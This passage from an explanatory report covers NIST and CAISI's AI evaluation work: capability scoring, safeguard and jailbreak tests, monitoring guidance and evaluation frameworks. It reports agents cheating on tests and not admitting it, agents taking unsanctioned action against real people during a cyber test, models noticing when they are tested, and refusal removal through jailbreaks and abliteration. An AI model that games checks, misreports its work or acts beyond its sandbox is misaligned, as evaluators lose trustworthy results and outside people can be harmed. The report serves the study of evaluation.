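CAISI combined results from many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method developed for human tests. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored roughly the same as GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. The formula has no term for the user or the setting,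 so the scores can rank models but can't show how much good or harm a model would do in a pharmacy.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on and tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running the downloaded model might use it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to continue in ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

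None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models did.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, soon followed. According to UK AISI's summary of the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it trailed the leading American models.

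### The case for testing a model directly

One model can end up in thousands of products, so testing it once before release can find a dangerous capability that would otherwise reach all of them. NIST could not run an ARIA-style test on every product, and before release there may be no product to test.

A developer may also alter a safeguard such as a filter, or a user may find a way around it, as the testers did with Claude in 2024. With an open-weight model, users can remove refusals altogether through a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore described its results from jailbreak prompts as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such models. Open-weight models also have no fixed deployment, so a test of one application may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in another.

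Testing with weaker safeguards and good tools helps estimate the worst case. If experts cannot get a model to perform a dangerous task under those conditions, a less skilled user is less likely to manage it. For a risk such as a biological attack, it makes sense to look for the capability before anyone uses it to cause harm.

These tests do not establish a worst case. US AISI and UK AISI had limited time with Claude and expected users to discover better techniques. They also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks. The online post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the original version of the model, similarly said that testers with shallow access may miss abilities that users later bring out.

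A high test score does not show how likely or how large the harm would be. A model that answers a multiple-choice question about a laboratory procedure may not help a novice carry it out. US AISI suggested studies to measure what difference AI assistance makes when people do practical laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the same capability can help a criminal find a flaw or a company repair it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise says that controlled tests of what systems can do do not assess today's real-world risks.

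A developer could reasonably delay releasing a model that can help with a catastrophic attack, even without a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is. But the pharmacy needs to know how much harm a wrong dose would do, and scores for hacking or biology don't measure that.

### Why agent tests fall between the two

An agent test covers a model and the software around it, which controls what tools the agent has, what it can remember and when it stops. Under the AI Risk Management Framework, the two together are already an AI system. But the testers usually build that software themselves, and nobody depends on the agent to get a job done.

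For its hijacking tests, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The replica let staff test whether an agent would send a phishing email without exposing real people to one. The tests do not show whether an employee would notice the action or a manager would have to approve it first. In its 2026 request for information, CAISI acknowledged that such conditions matter by asking how risks vary with the tools, the use and the method of deployment, and which human controls help.

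In some of UK AISI's tests of Claude, an expert stepped in when the agent failed a cyber task. The expert gave hints or corrected the agent's next step to find out how much help it needed. This is closer to how people work with AI than testing the model alone, although an expert investigating a model is not an ordinary user.

Agents being tested in a simulation can also act outside it. UK AISI reported in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

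### When the agent cheats

Agents can also score well without doing what the test is supposed to measure. In December 2025 NIST reported that a search of the centre's old evaluation records found models looking up answers online, disabling checks in software and crashing servers instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The centre counts these as cheating whether or not the model broke an explicit rule, because they make the measurement less valid.

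Successful cheating affected at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, the public set of 40 cyber challenges used in 2024, and at least 4.8% of the records for an internal test based on known software flaws.

Cheating can make a model look better at a skill than it is. It also distorts comparisons, because a model that follows the intended method may score below one that finds a shortcut. NIST cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking access to a website that hosted many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%. The centre recommends reading records of agents' actions, closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly. But the records may not be enough if they leave out the agent's reasons. CyberScoop reported that every model UK AISI tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

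Tighter test rules make a score easier to interpret, but they don't remove an agent's tendency to take forbidden shortcuts. An agent that takes them in a test may also do so when deployed, where the consequences depend on what it can access.

### The centre in late 2026

The centre took its present name when the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Its stated mission hardly changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats most of the 2025 announcement with "SI" in place of "AI".

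Control of the centre has been less stable. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, says the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

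Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political interference or to findings being softened to benefit the industry. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Without new reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's tests or conclusions have changed.

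## Guidance for organisations that test and monitor their own AI systems

A pharmacy chain cannot count on NIST to test its assistant, because the ARIA pilot covered only seven applications and the centre concentrates on the most advanced models. In 2025 and 2026, NIST published voluntary guidance for organisations that do their own testing. It covers benchmarks, the design of a whole evaluation, and monitoring once customers are using the system.

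### What a benchmark score establishes

In January 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). Software runs and scores these benchmarks without users. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently assess AI systems. It groups the practices into three steps: define the objective and select benchmarks, run the tests, then analyse and report the results. A pharmacy following these steps would decide what it needs to know before looking at a developer's scores, and might find that none of the scores measure it.

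NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The centre also asked readers when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, refers evaluators to the draft for the special problems of testing agents, such as how to isolate the test environment.

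In February 2026 the centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory followed with a statistical report, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* explains that its main distinction is between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of similar questions that the test questions come from.

Suppose the pharmacy writes 100 questions about medicines, and the assistant gets the same 80 right every time it takes the test. Its benchmark accuracy is then 80%, with no uncertainty. But the pharmacy is more interested in the assistant's accuracy on the thousands of similar questions it could have written. If the 100 are a random sample of those, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. A rival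 assistant that reliably gets 84 of the same questions right is better on this test, but may not be better on the wider set of questions.

Most models vary their answers from one attempt to the next. Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty this causes, but the uncertainty from sampling only 100 questions can be reduced only by adding more questions.

NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate both an AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The centre took a similar approach with GLM-5.2. NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. When the method's assumptions suited the data, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with less uncertainty.

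The method can also reveal differences between tests with similar average scores. A group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent than on the logic problems, but they did much better on some questions than on others. If the pharmacy's assistant tended to get the same questions wrong, staff might find those topics and block them. Errors that appeared only on some attempts would be harder to catch, because the assistant could answer a question correctly in testing and then get it wrong for a customer.

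NIST also found only a weak relationship between how hard one science benchmark's question writers thought their questions were and how hard the questions were for models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. If the second explanation is right, the pharmacy has another reason to be wary of a model's score on the pharmacists' licensing exam.

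No statistical method can make up for test questions that differ from the ones users ask. If staff write the 100 questions in textbook language, generalised accuracy describes performance on questions worded that way. Even a very narrow confidence interval would not show how well the system answers a worried parent who types half a sentence and leaves out the child's age.

### Monitoring after release

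In March 2026 the centre best known for testing models before release published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Seven of its eight authors worked at the centre and the eighth at the Information Technology Laboratory. The report combines a review of 87 papers with comments from three workshops that the centre ran in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium.

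Rao and colleagues call pre-deployment tests valuable but repeat NIST's earlier warning about controlled settings. They add that the same input can produce different outputs and that the context can change after release. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, the centre's own tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use.

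The report divides monitoring into six categories. The pharmacy could apply them as follows:

| Category | What the pharmacy might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about doses remain correct after the developer updates the model |
| Operational | Whether the assistant stays available at busy times |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the replies or trust them too much |
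| Security | Whether anyone is trying to extract customer data |
| Compliance | Whether the handling of health questions follows privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether many customers put off seeing a doctor |

The pharmacy would face several of the obstacles in the report. It sees its customers' questions but not how the developer trained the model, while the developer may know little about how the pharmacy uses it. The conversations are the best evidence of what goes wrong, but they contain private health information. Nobody has marked the correct answer to each new question, so a pharmacist would have to check a sample by hand. Customers may ignore a pop-up survey unless they are unhappy, which would make the responses unrepresentative.

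Other obstacles that workshop participants mentioned were the cost of thorough monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of incentives to report incidents. One participant said an organisation could take months to approve even a field study that was exempt from the rules on human subjects. By then, the developer might have replaced the model.

Human factors had the widest range of problems. They also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. ARIA's questionnaires address some of the same gaps. The workshop comments came from invited experts and consortium participants, and staff worked from notes instead of recordings. The comments show problems that practitioners encounter but don't measure how common those problems are.

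The report also describes difficulties more than it gives instructions. It leaves open who should monitor a system, how often, and what should trigger a new test. The pharmacy would learn why it should keep monitoring its assistant, but would have to work out most of the procedure itself.

### Building an evaluation around a purpose

NIST had begun work on a more general procedure in July 2025, with an outline for an international standard on TEVV. The *Outline* (2025) treats testing as one method of evaluation, which follows a strict and repeatable procedure. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. The pharmacy's supplier verifies the assistant by showing that it meets the written specification. To validate it, someone must also know the pharmacy's needs and its customers, because the specification itself may be wrong.

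NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its system is secure but tests only the model, leaving out the infrastructure around it. The findings may be accurate about the model, but they do not establish that the system is secure.

NIST intends to submit a full draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. After that, NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. In August 2026, NIST still listed only the outline.

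That month it published a different draft, NIST AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. The framework has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names and explains. For the pharmacy they might work like this:

1. Articulate and organise: the pharmacy states its objective, such as giving parents safe answers about children's doses, and organises the evaluation around it.
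2. Define and construct: it decides what counts as a safe answer, what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it carries out the tests and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for the decision to release the assistant, and what they leave uncertain.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) calls the resulting assessment a "TEVV-Athlon". It uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. An Event could be a session in which parents ask the assistant about a feverish child, and a Tool could be the questionnaire they fill in afterwards. The data might then inform a Block on over-reliance. The draft also includes an example assessment and practical advice on running one.

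Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, notes that NIST warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the pharmacy rewarded its supplier for a high score on 100 fixed questions, the supplier could improve the score without making the assistant safer. NIST recommends combining several methods and testing in real use. Marks expects organisations to come under pressure to turn the framework into a checklist anyway, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. He suggests asking what an evaluation did not test, and the pharmacy could usefully ask its supplier this.

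Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, and it has not been finalised. On 18 September, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. Five of its seven authors had also written the ARIA pilot report. The TEVV-Athlon framework leaves the choice of methods to the organisation, whereas the manual sets out the components of one approach.

The federal government is also preparing to test AI tools in its own offices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where those agencies can try out AI systems. In March 2026 the centre agreed to help GSA evaluate performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows", according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The plans include guidance for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their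 performance afterwards. GSA says that the centre will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the two will produce checklists for other agencies.

*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were already using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. This gives the centre access to employees using AI for their ordinary work, which its frontier-model tests lacked.

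### The wider argument for context

Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at NIST, has since argued for going further. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it. A benchmark can measure first-order effects, such as a correct answer about a dose, but not second-order effects. For example, it can't measure whether customers gradually stop phoning the pharmacist, who would have asked about their other medicines.

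One proposal is to run field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks. Such tests would come closer than the ARIA pilot to observing changes in behaviour, but their proponents acknowledge that even thousands of testers would not automatically reveal effects on the workforce or democracy.

Before running such a test, an organisation must decide what to look for. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for this, using the example of a railway company that wants AI to rank job applicants. The company consults managers, recruiters and others, and studies how hiring works now. If someone worries that recruiters will rely too much on the ranking, the company traces how this could happen. For example, recruiters who are short of time might accept the applicants at the top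 of the list.

The company can use that explanation to decide what evidence to collect, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. The team records this evidence in a "Context Brief", which also lists what remains uncertain. A test of the ranking model alone would miss the recruiters' habits. The railway example is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills or reliable internal records that the process requires.

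*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) addresses the problem of scale. It uses Waters's term "user entropy" for the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their work. Model tests usually treat this variation as noise, while small user studies capture it in ways that are hard to compare.

Schwartz and Waters illustrate the missing evidence with a workplace study, in which researchers observed employees taking on more tasks and doing more fragmented work. Capability scores might lead a company to expect higher productivity. They want to gather such evidence across many organisations and over time, and compare this with epidemiology, which follows what happens in a population after laboratory tests and clinical trials.

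Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is developing two shared resources. In a testing sandbox, large remote panels will use commercial AI systems for set tasks. A metrics hub will turn the results into indicators that organisations can compare. Sharing the infrastructure could reduce the cost to each organisation. However, the sandbox will use proxy tasks for high-stakes risks so, like ARIA, it will need evidence that the proxies resemble the real risks.

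### Tailored tests and comparable results

Designing an evaluation for one pharmacy costs more than running a ready-made benchmark, and the results may be hard to compare with another pharmacy's. Two business groups touched on these issues in their September 2025 comments on NIST's outline, but neither opposed tailored testing.

TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, welcomed NIST's decision to help organisations design suitable methods instead of prescribing them. It also asked for a library of standard metrics, with mathematical definitions, from which organisations could choose to suit their context. TechNet argued that the library would make results easier to compare between vendors and encourage automated tools that make testing cheaper.

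In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) asked for a standard way to classify the severity of problems, which he said would improve consistency and help organisations allocate resources. He did not complain that tailored tests were expensive. Both groups also asked for continuous monitoring and examples from particular sectors, which would give context a larger role in the standard.

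A metrics library would solve only part of the comparison problem. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which means little unless the reader knows 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions. Two suppliers could use the same formula and still produce figures that the pharmacy cannot compare, if one tested questions from pharmacists and the other questions from parents. A fair comparison would require the same questions and conditions for both, and these might not match the pharmacy's own.

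NIST's outline acknowledged a trade-off between broad and narrow measures. An evaluator can use surveys to study a broad idea such as user satisfaction, but this may take longer, cost more and give less precise results. A narrower measure may be more reliable but reveal less about what the organisation wanted to know. Since budgets are limited, NIST proposed to include guidance on balancing thoroughness against resources and on using risk to decide where to concentrate effort.

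NIST also still runs standardised tests. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a NIST programme in which volunteers submit models for testing on hidden data, with common metrics and scoring. Its first three uses are quantum dots, genomics and events in video. One test, on recognising public safety events in images, has 3,000 trials and uses a detection cost function, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. Such a function normally assigns a penalty to each missed event and each false alarm. Someone still has to set those penalties by deciding, for example, how much worse it is to miss a fire than to send a fire engine unnecessarily, and the right answer may differ between cities.

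The pharmacy could combine the two approaches by using a shared benchmark to narrow ten assistants to two, then spending its limited budget on observing customers use those two. This would be much cheaper than field-testing all ten. But if the benchmark measured the wrong thing, it might already have eliminated the best assistant for the pharmacy's customers.
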